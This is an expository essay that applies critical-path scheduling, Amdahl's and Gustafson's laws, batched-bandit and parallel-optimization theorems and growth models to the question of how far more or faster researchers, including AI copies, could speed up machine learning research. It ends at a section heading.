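# Critical-path and Amdahl's-law analysis of research programs

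## Research as a network of steps that wait for one another

A research program consists of steps, some of which cannot begin until others have given results. For example, researchers cannot test whether three improvements work well together until they have built all three. Critical-path analysis finds the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest. The project cannot take less time than that chain, however many people work on it. Amdahl's law is a simpler rule from computer engineering about the same kind of limit. It gives the greatest speedup a job can get from extra processors when some share of the job has to run on one.

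Planners have used critical-path analysis since the late 1950s, at first for engineering projects and weapons development, and computer engineers have argued about Amdahl's law since 1967. Both apply fairly well to machine learning research. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, writes the code, starts a training run (the computation in which the model learns from data) and waits for the result, which often determines what to try next. More researchers can try more changes at once, but they still have to wait for a run to finish before they can read its result. The speed of the research therefore depends on how much of it has to happen in sequence, and on how much of that sequence is thinking, since thinking faster shortens only that part.

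### Origins in engineering, missiles and computers

The critical path method began at the chemical company DuPont, where a group started asking in late 1956 whether electronic computers could help manage large engineering projects. The computer maker Remington Rand lent the group a mathematician, James Kelley, who worked with DuPont's Morgan Walker. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) described their method, which begins by separating planning from scheduling. A planner writes down a project's jobs and which must come before which, before anyone adds durations, costs or dates. To draw the plan as a diagram, the planner asks what comes immediately before each job, what comes immediately after it, and what can go on at the same time. Kelley and Walker thought the diagram "almost trivial" as science, but its use in planning was new, and planners had already drawn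 projects of up to 1,600 jobs this way.

Kelley and Walker also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which it can be done. A manager can usually shorten a job by spending more on people or better equipment, but not below this limit. For example, ten men may be available for a job that has room for only five. A training run also has a minimum duration, and hiring another researcher doesn't lower it.

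The U.S. Navy wanted a similar tool for research, so in January 1958 it started PERT, the Program Evaluation Research Task, to track the program that produced the Polaris missile. The planners expected the program's network to contain 5,000 events or more. The Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) named three things that set research apart from other work. Much of it is intellectual activity, which is harder to schedule than physical activity. It is new by definition, so there is little past experience for estimating durations. Its results are also unpredictable, so the plan keeps changing. To deal with uncertain durations, the planners asked engineers for a range of times instead of a single figure. They could deal with the changing plan only by revising it often, and steps that nobody can plan in advance require different mathematics.

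Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against the decade-old prediction that single computers were near their limit and that progress would come from connecting many of them (Amdahl, 1967). He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in production went on managing data, and that this housekeeping seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might cut the share by a factor of two, though hardly by three, so the housekeeping alone would limit the gain to between five and seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing became faster by nearly the same factor. The paper contains no equations, and the formula now called Amdahl's law is a later restatement. The choice he described, between adding processors and making them faster, applies equally to researchers.

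### Work, span and the critical path

A dependency graph shows a program's steps, with an arrow from one step to another if the second needs the first's result. (Computer scientists usually draw the steps as points, while Kelley and Walker drew them as arrows, but the calculations come out the same.) In an invented six-step program, a team builds a baseline model, tries three modifications of it, tests them in combination, and then does one long final training run. Thinking time covers design, coding and interpretation, and run time is the wait for the experiment to finish.

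| Step | Needs the result of | Thinking (days) | Running (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New optimizer | baseline | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| New data | baseline | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| New architecture | baseline | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Combined test | all three modifications | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Final run | combined test | 1 | 10 | 11 |

(An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and an architecture is the layout of the model's parts.)

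The *work* of a program is the time one worker would need to do all its steps one after another. Here it is 39 days, assuming the worker waits for each run to finish before starting anything else. The *span* is the time the program takes with unlimited workers. We find it by going through the graph from the start and recording the earliest day each step can end. The baseline ends on day 3. The optimizer can then end on day 8, the data step on day 9 and the architecture on day 11. The combined test needs all three, so it cannot start before day 11. It ends on day 17, and the final run ends on day 28. The span is therefore 28 days. The *critical path*, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, runs through the baseline, the architecture, the combined test and the final run.

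The other two steps have slack, which Kelley and Walker call "float". The optimizer could be three days late and the data step two days late without moving the final date. Halving the time of the data step would not make the program finish any sooner. Each day lost on the architecture, however, delays the final date by a day.

Computer scientists write T_1 for the work, T_∞ for the span and T_P for the time that P workers take. Shun's MIT lecture *Races and Parallelism* (2018) gives two lower limits on T_P. The work law is T_P ≥ T_1/P, since P workers can do at most P days of work in a day. The span law is T_P ≥ T_∞, since adding workers can't shorten the longest chain of dependent steps. By the span law, a team can be at most T_1/T_∞ times as fast as a single worker. Computer scientists call this ratio the parallelism of the program. In the example it is 39/28, or 1.39, and three workers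 are enough to reach it.

Even the speedup of 1.39 slightly overstates the benefit of extra workers, because a single researcher need not sit idle during a run. A researcher who starts the architecture experiment, works on the data while it runs, and then turns to the optimizer finishes the whole program in 34 days. Compared with that, adding unlimited colleagues gives a speedup of only 1.21.

The calculation so far assumes that every step takes exactly as long as planned. When durations are uncertain, the average finishing date is usually later than the date calculated from average durations. Suppose the architecture step takes either 6 or 10 days with equal chances, and the data step either 3 or 9. Their averages are still 8 and 6. But the combined test has to wait for both modifications, and that wait averages 8.75 days instead of 8, because a slow data step can now delay the program when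 the architecture step goes well. The effect grows when many branches meet at one point. Kelley and Walker could calculate when a step was likely to start under such conditions, but they could not settle on a good measure of how critical a step is when the critical path itself depends on chance.

### How many workers are worth having

Amdahl's law needs only one number about a job, its serial fraction f: the share that workers cannot divide among themselves. With P workers the speedup is

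speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/P),

and as P grows without limit this approaches 1/f. If half of a job is serial, no number of workers can do it more than twice as fast.

In the six-step program, the baseline, the combined test and the final run must each be done alone, and together they take 20 of the 39 days. If those 20 days are the serial part, f is 0.51 and Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 1.95, compared with 1.39 from the graph. The two limits differ because Amdahl's formula treats the 19 days of modifications as endlessly divisible, so that nineteen workers could finish them in one day. But the architecture step alone takes eight days, because somebody has to design the change, write it and wait for it to train, and adding a second person does not shorten the training run.

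Shun gives a starker case, a graph of eighteen equal steps, three of which have to run alone. Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 6, but the longest chain has nine steps, so the true cap is 2. The error is always an overestimate, because every step that must run alone lies on the critical path, so the span is at least as long as the serial part and usually longer. A limit calculated from the serial fraction of a research program therefore overstates how much extra workers can help, unless the rest of the program can be split into arbitrarily small pieces.

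Both laws say what P workers cannot do. A third result says what they can count on:

T_P ≤ (T_1 − T_∞)/P + T_∞.

Brent proved this bound in 1974 as a lemma in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. Let w be the number of workers who would be busy on a given day if the program had unlimited workers. A team of P workers can finish that day's work in w/P days, rounded up, which is at most (w + P − 1)/P. Over all T_∞ days, the values of w sum to the total work, T_1, so the team needs at most T_1/P + T_∞(P − 1)/P days, which is the bound above in another form. Brent assumed that every operation takes one unit of time, but a longer step can easily be split into consecutive day-long pieces.

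In the example, three workers would all be busy on each of days 4 to 8, while one or two would be enough on every other day. With only two workers, those five days become ten and the program takes 33 days, just inside the bound of 33.5. The manager can reduce this to 31 days by assigning one worker to the architecture straight away and leaving the optimizer and the data to the other.

| Workers | Amdahl's law (days) | Best schedule (days) | Scheduling bound (days) |
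|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 29.5 | 31 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 28 | 31.7 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 28 | 28 |

The scheduling bound holds without clever management, as long as no worker is left idle while a step is ready to start. Amarasinghe, Leiserson and Ragan-Kelley (2021), in *Homework 5*, had their MIT students prove it for any such "greedy" schedule. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, shows that a greedy schedule takes at most twice as long as the best possible one. So if a program's work and span are known, its duration is fairly predictable for any team size, and the order in which people pick up tasks changes it by at most a factor of two.

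Extra workers shrink only the first term of the bound. How much that helps depends on how broad the program is, and a program of six steps is small. A program with the same span of 28 days but 2,800 days of work would have a parallelism of 100. Ten workers would then be guaranteed a speedup of at least 9.2, close to the maximum of 10. A hundred workers would be guaranteed at least 50, and a thousand at least 91. Beyond that, more workers would add very little. Chen advises programmers to have about ten times as much parallelism as processors, and the same ratio would suit a research manager who wants every new hire to contribute fully.

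These figures leave out the time lost to coordination. Brent ignored the time that processors need to fetch data and communicate, and Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do the work of about 1.8. Research teams lose time to meetings, duplicated effort and misunderstandings rather than memory conflicts. Coordination can only add time, so the span law still holds, but the scheduling bound does not and is best treated as optimistic for human teams.

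Another reservation is that the span depends on the plan, and a better plan may have a shorter one. Some arrows represent logical dependencies, such as the combined test's need for the three modifications. Others reflect a shortage or a habit. If the team's computers can handle only one experiment at a time, the three middle runs have to queue and the program takes 30 days even with unlimited researchers. If instead the team is willing to start the modifications before the baseline has given its result, it can finish in 25 days, at the risk of having built on a faulty baseline.

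### Researchers who think faster

Adding workers leaves the chain as it is. Speeding up the workers shortens it, though only in part. Let s be thinking speed, the number of times faster than a human that one researcher does the mental part of a step, coding included. The critical path of the example contains 10 days of thinking (2 for the baseline, 5 for the architecture, 2 for the combined test and 1 for the final run) and 18 days of running. A team with enough members, all of whom think s times as fast, therefore needs

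10/s + 18 days.

This is 23 days at s = 2, 19 at s = 10 and 18.3 at s = 30, and infinitely fast thinkers would need 18. The first tenfold increase in speed saves nine days, and any further increase saves at most one more, because the researchers already spend nearly all their time waiting.

In general,

chain time = thinking time / s + run time.

Amdahl's law applies here too, but the serial fraction is now the share of the critical path spent running experiments, which is 18 of 28 days, or 64 percent. If a team already has enough members, faster thinking can speed up its work by a factor of at most 28/18, or 1.56. A program whose critical path was 90 percent thinking could go up to ten times as fast. This serial fraction is easy to confuse with the one that limits the gain from adding workers, and the two can differ widely for the same program. For example, a long chain of theoretical arguments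 with no experiments gains nothing from extra workers but speeds up in proportion to how fast the workers think.

The rule holds only if the critical path stays the same chain when s changes. It does in the example, because the architecture step has both the most thinking and the longest run of the three modifications. But suppose the data step took 1 day of thinking and 4 of running. At human speed, the architecture step would still determine the finish date, because it takes 8 days and the data step would take 5. Once s exceeded 4, the data step would take longer, and the floor would rise from 18 days to 19. With very fast thinkers, the critical path is the chain with the longest total run time, which may not be the chain that limits human researchers. Even a correct account of their bottlenecks today may therefore not apply to their successors.

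The program can take less than 18 days only if the runs are shortened. Halving every run time leaves 9 days of running on the chain, so with s = 30 the program takes about 9.3 days. Doubling the thinking speed from 30 to 60 instead would save four hours.

| | One researcher, who waits out each run (days) | Unlimited researchers (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 39 | 28 |
| Thinking 30 times faster | 22.6 | 18.3 |
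| Thinking 30 times faster, run times halved | 11.6 | 9.3 |

One researcher who thinks thirty times faster would finish this program in 22.6 days, while ordinary researchers would need at least 28, however many there were. This result depends on the program being narrow and including only 22 days of running time. More generally, one fast thinker can, within limits, replace many slow ones by doing their tasks in turn, but many slow thinkers cannot finish in one day a piece of reasoning that takes each of them five.

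The formula also assumes that the experiments stay fixed, but researchers who could think much faster than their experiments run would change them. They might spend a subjective month working out which of two runs is worth starting, write more efficient training code, or get an answer from a smaller model. Each of these uses thinking to reduce the time spent on runs, so s lowers the second term of the formula as well as the first. How far this can go, what speeds AI systems can reach, and how long a useful training run takes are all empirical questions about machine learning.

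### A larger program in the same time

Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), a well-known criticism of the law, reported on work at Sandia National Laboratories with a 1,024-processor machine. Amdahl's formula limits the speedup on such a machine to about 200 for a job with a serial fraction of 0.4 percent. Gustafson's group reported speedups between 1,016 and 1,021 on three practical problems, including beam stress and unstable fluid flow.

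The arithmetic was correct, but Amdahl's formula keeps the problem the same size while the number of processors grows. Gustafson pointed out that hardly anyone outside academic research uses computers that way. People who get a bigger machine give it a bigger problem. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, up to the longest calculation they are willing to wait for. The parallel part grows with the problem, while serial tasks such as loading the program take about as long as before. If a machine with P processors spends a fraction f′ of its time on serial parts, a single processor would need f′ + (1 − f′)P times as long for the same enlarged job. This "scaled speedup" rises linearly with P and has no upper limit.

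Research programs grow in the same way. If the six-step team has thirty researchers, and computers to match, it will probably find work for the twenty-seven who would otherwise be idle. It can try ten optimizers, ten data sets and ten architectures instead of one of each. If the steps take as long as before, the program now contains 210 days of work and still ends on day 28, a scaled speedup of 7.5. One researcher who thinks thirty times as fast and keeps all the runs going side by side could finish this larger program in about 21 days.

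Gustafson's reply is right about the amount that gets done, which is what matters for many purposes, but the work still finishes on the same date. A sensible team tries its most promising ideas first, so whether thirty modifications bring the field much further than three in those 28 days depends on how good the other twenty-seven are. A finer grid reliably gives a better answer for a beam, but there is no such assurance in research. If the next important idea can only occur to someone who has seen the final run, running more experiments at once does not bring it any closer. Researchers also need machines to run their experiments on, whereas Gustafson's processors did the whole job. Thirty experiments at once take roughly ten times the computing power of three, so if a laboratory gains researchers but no computers, the experiments have to wait in a queue.

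### Why AI researchers changed the question

For most of the history of these methods, the distinction between having more researchers and having faster ones had little practical use. A laboratory could hire people and give them better tools, but it could not make them think thirty times as fast. Hiring was also slow and expensive enough that few research programs came near the point where another person would have nothing to do.

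An AI system that can do research would loosen both constraints. Because it is software, its owner can start another copy whenever a computer is free to run it, without waiting years to train another researcher. Faster hardware or more efficient software can also make each copy think faster. Forecasts of how this would change the pace of research therefore depend heavily on the quantities in this section. In the small research program above, a million copies at human speed give a speedup of 1.39. If they also think thirty times faster, the speedup is 2.13, and halving the run times as well raises it to 4.2. The dispute is about the gap between these speedups and the number of workers. People who expect very rapid progress must believe that real research is much broader than this example, that its runs are much shorter, or that good thinking can make many of them unnecessary.

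Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, starts from two well-known 2024 forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined hundreds of millions of AI agents compressing a decade of research into a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote of a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would do a century's worth of biology in a decade. Liang applies Amdahl's reasoning to both, treating human judgment as the serial part. In the model, a task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot guess what the person in charge would want. A human has to make those decisions and check and correct the rest. Better systems lower the human effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

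Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is close to an assumption, "essentially bookkeeping", and the paper's simulations work out the model's consequences without testing whether it is true. The most important assumption here is that people stay in charge of the novel decisions. Liang's model excludes systems that set their own aims and need no human instructions, which are roughly what the boldest forecasts describe. If AI researchers came to make the novel decisions themselves, and made them well, this bottleneck would disappear, but the wait for experiments would remain. Liang leaves that wait out of the model too, as a further delay on top of the human one, and gives the example of clinical trials, which take years even if the drug was designed in seconds. In machine learning, the corresponding delay is the training run, which happens on computers and can take minutes to months.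 The AI researchers would have to run on the same computers, so adding copies or speeding them up may take capacity away from the experiments they are waiting for.

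## What mathematics says when the next experiment depends on the last result

The calculations so far assume that the whole dependency graph is known in advance. Construction planners can usually draw theirs before work starts, but researchers discover much of their graph as they go. An experiment may fail and need repeating, or its result may suggest an unplanned step. Mathematicians have analysed several simplified versions of this problem, and the value of extra workers differs enormously between them. In some versions, a few large batches of experiments do almost as well as a long sequence, while in others a thousand simultaneous experiments bring the answer hardly any closer than one does.

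### Waiting for the slowest study or the fastest

Uncertain durations are the mildest complication. As in the six-step program, a step that waits for several others usually starts later than their average durations suggest. Suppose three parallel studies each take 5 or 9 days with equal chances, for an average of 7 days each. A step that needs all three waits 8.5 days on average, because all three finish on day 5 only one time in eight. Schedulers call this extra delay merge bias.

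The Navy's PERT method ignored the chance that a path other than the critical one would finish last. As Ballesteros-Pérez (2017) explains in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, a PERT planner asks for an optimistic duration O, a most likely duration L and a pessimistic duration P for each activity, takes (O + 4L + P)/6 as the mean, and adds up the means along the critical path. PERT's designers admitted in 1959 that the resulting estimates were "always too small", and the forecasts were wrong so consistently that the U.S. Air Force commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation. In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) separated the errors in individual activities from those in the network as a whole. They found that errors in individual activities partly cancelled and that the exact shape of the probability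 distribution hardly mattered, but that the calculated finish was too early unless one path was clearly longer than all the others.

Merge bias also makes deadlines harder to meet than they appear. If a manager in the example promises the results of all three studies by day 7, each study has an even chance of being ready, but the chance that all three are ready is only one in eight. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project of this kind, in which a manager relying on PERT would have thought the chances were very good when they were very poor. The error is largest when the parallel paths have similar average lengths and very uncertain durations. A research program that tries many similar ideas at once fits this description well.

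When a step needs only one success, three researchers can attempt it independently, and the program can continue as soon as the fastest one finishes. If each attempt takes 5 or 9 days, as before, the wait is 5 days unless all three are slow, so it averages 5.5 days. On average, this saves a day and a half compared with a single attempt but uses 16.5 researcher-days instead of 7.

In this example, adding researchers can't bring the time below 5 days, because no attempt is faster than that. Other problems have no such minimum. If a researcher has a 1 percent chance of finding a solution on any given day, however long the search has already lasted, the average wait is 100 days for one researcher and about 10.5 days for ten, so ten researchers are almost ten times as fast as one. But if the program needs solutions to ten such problems, with one researcher on each, the average wait for all ten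 is about 290 days.

The racing calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Ten researchers with the same training, or ten copies of one AI system, may well try the same approach and fail for the same reason. A team does better if it races different approaches. *Planning R & D Projects Using GERT* (Enlow and Pritsker, 1969) gives the example of a manufacturer that needs extremely pure silicon crystals. Its researchers can look for a substitute material, refine the crystals after growing them, or improve the growing process.

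### Steps that fail and have to be repeated

GERT, the method that Enlow and Pritsker used, came out of a study of the countdown for NASA's Apollo spacecraft. In *GERT*, Pritsker (1966) drew each activity as an arrow and gave it a probability as well as a duration. At an "AND" point the project waits for the slowest of the incoming activities, and at an "INCLUSIVE-OR" point it continues after the fastest. An arrow can also lead back to an earlier point, for example when engineers have to repeat a test. Pritsker could solve a network exactly only if it had no "AND" or "INCLUSIVE-OR" points, and he offered approximations for networks that did.

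Enlow and Pritsker thought that the older planning methods did not suit research because they assume that a team will follow every path in the diagram and never go back to an earlier step. If an experiment takes 10 days and works one time in four, a lone researcher who repeats it until it works needs four attempts, or 40 days, on average. The number of attempts has no upper limit, and about 6 percent of the time the first ten will all fail. Four researchers who try simultaneously, and try again together if they all fail, need about 15 days on average. Adding more researchers cannot bring the time below 10 days.

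This calculation assumes that earlier failures don't change the next attempt's chance of success. Enlow and Pritsker warned that a loop is only appropriate if each new attempt starts under the same circumstances as the last. Otherwise, they recommended drawing the attempts one after another, each with its own duration and chance of success. In one of their diagrams, the team re-examines the original need after the fifth failure.

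Learning from failure makes extra researchers less valuable. Let the chance of success start at 25% and rise by 25 percentage points after each failure. The lone researcher needs about 22 days instead of 40. Four researchers working in parallel still need about 13 days, if the team learns no more from four failures in the same round than from one. The speedup from having four researchers therefore falls from 2.7 to 1.7, because they cannot use each other's results until the round is over.

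### How many rounds a search needs

A *round* is a batch of experiments that start together, before any of their results is known. Counting rounds gives a simple measure of how serial a problem is. For example, a program may have gone through a million recorded changes, one of which introduced a fault. Every version before that change works and every version after it fails. A single tester would start with the middle version, discard half of the history, and repeat. With k tests per round, the team can divide the remaining versions into k + 1 equal parts and keep only one of them. For N versions, it needs

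log N / log(k + 1)

rounds, rounded up.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |

Three testers are twice as fast as one, but it takes 999 to be ten times as fast. No strategy does better for this kind of test. Because the versions are in order, k tests can produce only k + 1 different patterns of success and failure, so r rounds can distinguish at most (k + 1)^r cases.

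If the changes don't depend on one another, the team can build versions that contain any selection of them and find the faulty one in a single round. It numbers the changes in binary, which takes twenty digits, and runs twenty tests at once. The first test includes every change whose first digit is 1, the second includes every change whose second digit is 1, and so on. A test fails exactly when it includes the faulty change, so the pattern of failures gives that change's number. Tests of the ordinary kind need two rounds even when the team runs 1,998 of them. Thinking about how to design an experiment can therefore reduce the number of rounds as well as shorten each one.

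### Running the continuations in advance

A team can also save rounds by running possible follow-up experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different follow-up, the team can run the first experiment and all three follow-ups at once, then discard the two irrelevant ones. Running a sequence of five such experiments all at once requires 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments. Less ambitious plans require far fewer.

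| Rounds | Experiments the team runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 121 |

The team can finish in two rounds, for example, by running every possibility for the first three experiments (13) and then every possibility for the remaining two (4). That takes 17 experiments, about three times as many as running the five one at a time. Finishing in one round takes 121, about seven times as many as finishing in two. The number also rises very quickly with the length of the sequence, and completing a sequence of twenty in one round would take about 1.7 billion experiments. With 121 experiments per round, a team can move at most five times as fast as a sequential one, however long the sequence is.

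A team that can predict its results needs fewer spare experiments. It can prepare only the follow-up to the result it expects, then the follow-up to that one, and so on. If each prediction is right with probability q, a round of k experiments advances the sequence by 1 + q + … + q^(k−1) steps on average, which never exceeds 1/(1 − q). If predictions are right 80 percent of the time, five experiments per round advance it by 3.4 steps on average, and no number of experiments can raise that average above 5. An experiment with a predictable result teaches researchers little, so prediction helps least with the experiments they most need to do.

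All of this assumes that somebody can list the possible outcomes, or at least the decisions they might lead to. An experiment that measures a number has endless possible results, but if the team will only ask whether the number is above 10, there are only two possible next steps. The method fails when a surprising result calls for a follow-up that nobody had thought of. It also fails when the next experiment uses what the last one produced. To train a model further, for example, researchers need the model itself, with its billions of numbers, and they cannot prepare for every model the first run might produce.

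### Choosing from a list

Mathematicians have studied the effect of rounds most thoroughly in *bandit problems*, named after the slot machines a gambler chooses between. In the medical version, a doctor has two treatments and T patients, and wants to find the better treatment while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. The *regret* is the total benefit that patients lose, on average, because some of them got the worse treatment. In the standard problem, the doctor sees each patient's result before treating the next. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) examines how much the regret increases when results come in only a few batches, as they do in clinical trials.

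Their doctor gives each treatment to half of the first batch. If one treatment is clearly ahead, all later patients get it, and if neither is, the doctor splits the next batch in the same way. The last batch gets whichever treatment is ahead by then, however narrowly. With M batches of the right sizes, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). For a million patients, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, this gives:

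| Batches | Regret grows as | Value for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| One per patient | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

In a trial of a million patients, four or five batches work nearly as well as updating after every patient. Perchet and colleagues proved that about log₂ log T batches, where T is the number of patients, are enough for the total loss from giving patients the worse treatment to grow at the best possible rate. They also proved that no other policy with the same number of batches can do much better. A few batches are enough because a small first batch reveals a large difference between treatments. A small difference takes many patients to detect, but each patient on the worse treatment loses little in the meantime. The batches therefore have to grow. With three batches,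 the doctor would look at the results after about 2,700 patients and again after about 140,000. Batches of equal size do much worse, because the first one exposes too many people to the worse treatment.

The paper also includes simulations, with one comparison based on a study that checked patients six months after treatment. With that wait between batches, the paper's method would take a year and a half, while a standard method called UCB2 would use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years. UCB2 generally had lower regret, though for some trial sizes the paper's method did better with five batches than UCB2 did with about fifty.

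*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended these results to any number of options. After each batch, its method drops the options that are clearly behind and tests the rest equally. About log log T batches are again necessary and sufficient for the best worst-case growth rate. A doctor who also wants to do nearly as well as possible on easier problems, where one option is far ahead, needs about log T batches, or roughly 14 for a million patients. Gao and colleagues also showed that choosing batch sizes during the trial, based on earlier results, has essentially no advantage over fixing them at the start. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) covers options that share features, so that testing one gives information about others.

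Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when they choose between optimizers or settings from a list. Unlike the doctor, they harm nobody by testing a bad option and only waste computing time. If only the final choice matters, they can test every option as often as necessary in a single round. Further rounds save computing power because the team can stop testing options that are clearly worse. With enough researchers and computers, the work of choosing from a fixed list therefore has almost no serial part.

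### Following a trail

In other searches, extra workers help very little. Suppose each of a million numbered boxes contains a slip of paper with the number of another box chosen at random, and the task is to start at box 1, follow the slips, and report the number on the twentieth. One person opening one box per round needs twenty rounds. A team of 999 can open the next box on the trail and 998 others each round, but the others are guesses. After the first round, the chance that the team has already opened the next box is about 0.1 percent. That chance rises by about the same amount each round, and over the whole trail the team saves a fifth of a round on average.

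The fault search also had a million possibilities and took twenty rounds with one test at a time. Suppose every round in both searches takes a day of thinking and a day of waiting for a result.

| | Finding the faulty change (days) | Following the trail (days) |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 40 | 40 |
| 999 researchers | 4 | 39.6 |
| One researcher who thinks 30 times faster | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Adding copies is much better for the first problem and nearly useless for the second. Faster thinking helps equally with both, but the daily wait for a result limits the gain to a factor of two.

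Finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, known as convex optimization, can resemble either search. With a single variable, the slope changes sign at the lowest point, so the searcher is looking for a threshold, and k measurements per round narrow the range by a factor of k + 1. With many variables, the searcher may have to follow a trail. Arkadi Nemirovski proved a limit on parallel search in 1994, and Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer proved one in 2018 for the ordinary way of measuring distance. They considered surfaces with sharp creases in d variables and allowed the number of simultaneous measurements to be as large as any fixed power of d. For roughly the first d^(1/3) rounds, on the hardest surfaces, no method does substantially better than one that measures the slope at a single point per round. In 2019 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues raised this limit to about √d rounds,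 after which parallel methods start to help. For a million variables, the two limits are about 100 and 1,000 rounds.

The hardest surfaces consist of many flat planes tilted in random directions. At any point, the searcher can see only the highest plane, and has to move down the planes already found before the next one appears. Guessing the next plane's direction doesn't help, because with many variables a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. So the extra measurements show the same planes again, just as the team's extra boxes almost never lie on the trail.

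The bandit theorems and the optimization theorems are consistent because they deal with different kinds of information. In a bandit problem, all the options are known from the start and a result only changes how good they look, whereas in the optimization problems each result shows where to look next.

### Calculations that resist division

The team searching for the twentieth slip lacks information. Other problems are slow even though all the information is available from the start and only the calculation remains. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions because each square depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the stack goes faster with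 more solvers. In the previous section's terms, the two then have the same work but very different spans.

Formally, a problem with an input of size N is parallel if a circuit of simple logical components can solve it in a number of layers that grows no faster than some power of log N, with the number of components in each layer growing no faster than some power of N. Otherwise it is *inherently serial*. The standard example is working out the output of a given circuit of logic gates. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, since each one needs the outputs of earlier gates, and nobody has found a general shortcut. Any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time (one that grows as a power of N) can be converted into this one, so a fast parallel solution to the circuit problem would give a fast parallel solution to all of them. Most specialists consider such a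 solution very unlikely, but nobody has proved it impossible, and Liu and colleagues state as an assumption that none exists.

Predicting the motion of many colliding particles is in the same category, because an arrangement of billiard balls can simulate any computer. Enough processors could sometimes shorten such a calculation, but the number needed usually grows exponentially, as it did when the team ran every continuation in advance.

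Liu and colleagues mention two limits to their argument. The definition concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much easier to compute in parallel. They recommend looking for a coarser question that is still useful, such as whether a number is prime, which is easier to answer than finding its factors.

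They also cite experiments in which language models solved mathematics problems better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several shorter ones, given the same total amount of generated text. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about well-organised teams, whose members could divide a problem or check each other's steps instead of just voting. The only way to speed up reasoning that really is serial is to carry out each step faster. Training a model has a similar structure, since each update starts from the numbers that the previous update produced.

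### What the theorems leave out

Most of these results count rounds as if they all took equal time. In practice a large round lasts as long as its slowest experiment, so merge bias applies again. If each test in the fault search takes 5 or 9 days with equal probability, a single tester needs 140 days on average for twenty rounds. A team running 999 tests at once will almost certainly wait 9 days in each of its two rounds, or 18 days in all. The speedup is then 7.8 instead of 10. A sensible team would not always wait for the last result, because it could start new experiments whenever it had learned enough to choose them.

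The search for the faulty change also depended on every test being right. If each test has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, a single tester has a 36 percent chance of completing twenty rounds without a mistake. Running every test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 98 percent. The repetitions can run at the same time, so unreliable experiments are a reason to add workers.

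The theorems also assume that choosing the next experiment takes no time. They limit only the number of experiments or rounds. A human team would need a long time to design 121 experiments or interpret 999 results. Fast thinkers would come closer to this assumption, so large rounds would be more useful to them than to people.

The bandit theorems guarantee that a few rounds are enough for every problem that meets their conditions, while the lower bounds for optimization show only that some surfaces defeat every parallel method. Researchers usually know something about the problem they are working on, and they may never meet a surface as difficult as the ones in the proofs. The lower bounds therefore show that many simultaneous experiments cannot be relied on to replace a sequence, but not that machine learning research is serial.

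These theorems assume that the question and the options stay fixed, which is the condition research most often violates. Researchers regularly invent a new option after seeing how the existing ones failed, which a doctor in a bandit problem never does, and none of these theorems gives the number of rounds they need before such an idea occurs to them. A single project usually involves both comparing known options and coming up with new ones. A team may compare fifty versions of an optimizer in one round, notice that all fifty fail late in training, and spend the next month investigating why. More copies would shorten the comparison, but they could not have started on the explanation before somebody had seen the failure.

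## Growth models with and without a ceiling on parallel research

The theorems about rounds each concern one well-defined problem. Economists instead describe a whole field of research with a formula that relates its rate of progress to the number of people working in it. In the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995,

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology, I is the research input (usually the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The *parallelization exponent* λ measures how much a larger workforce helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is smaller, the rate less than doubles.

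Economists call such models semi-endogenous. When β is positive, steady progress requires an ever larger research effort. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* observes that when people in the effective altruism community, which has produced many AI forecasts, have used a growth model, they have almost always chosen a semi-endogenous one.

### An exponent instead of a limit

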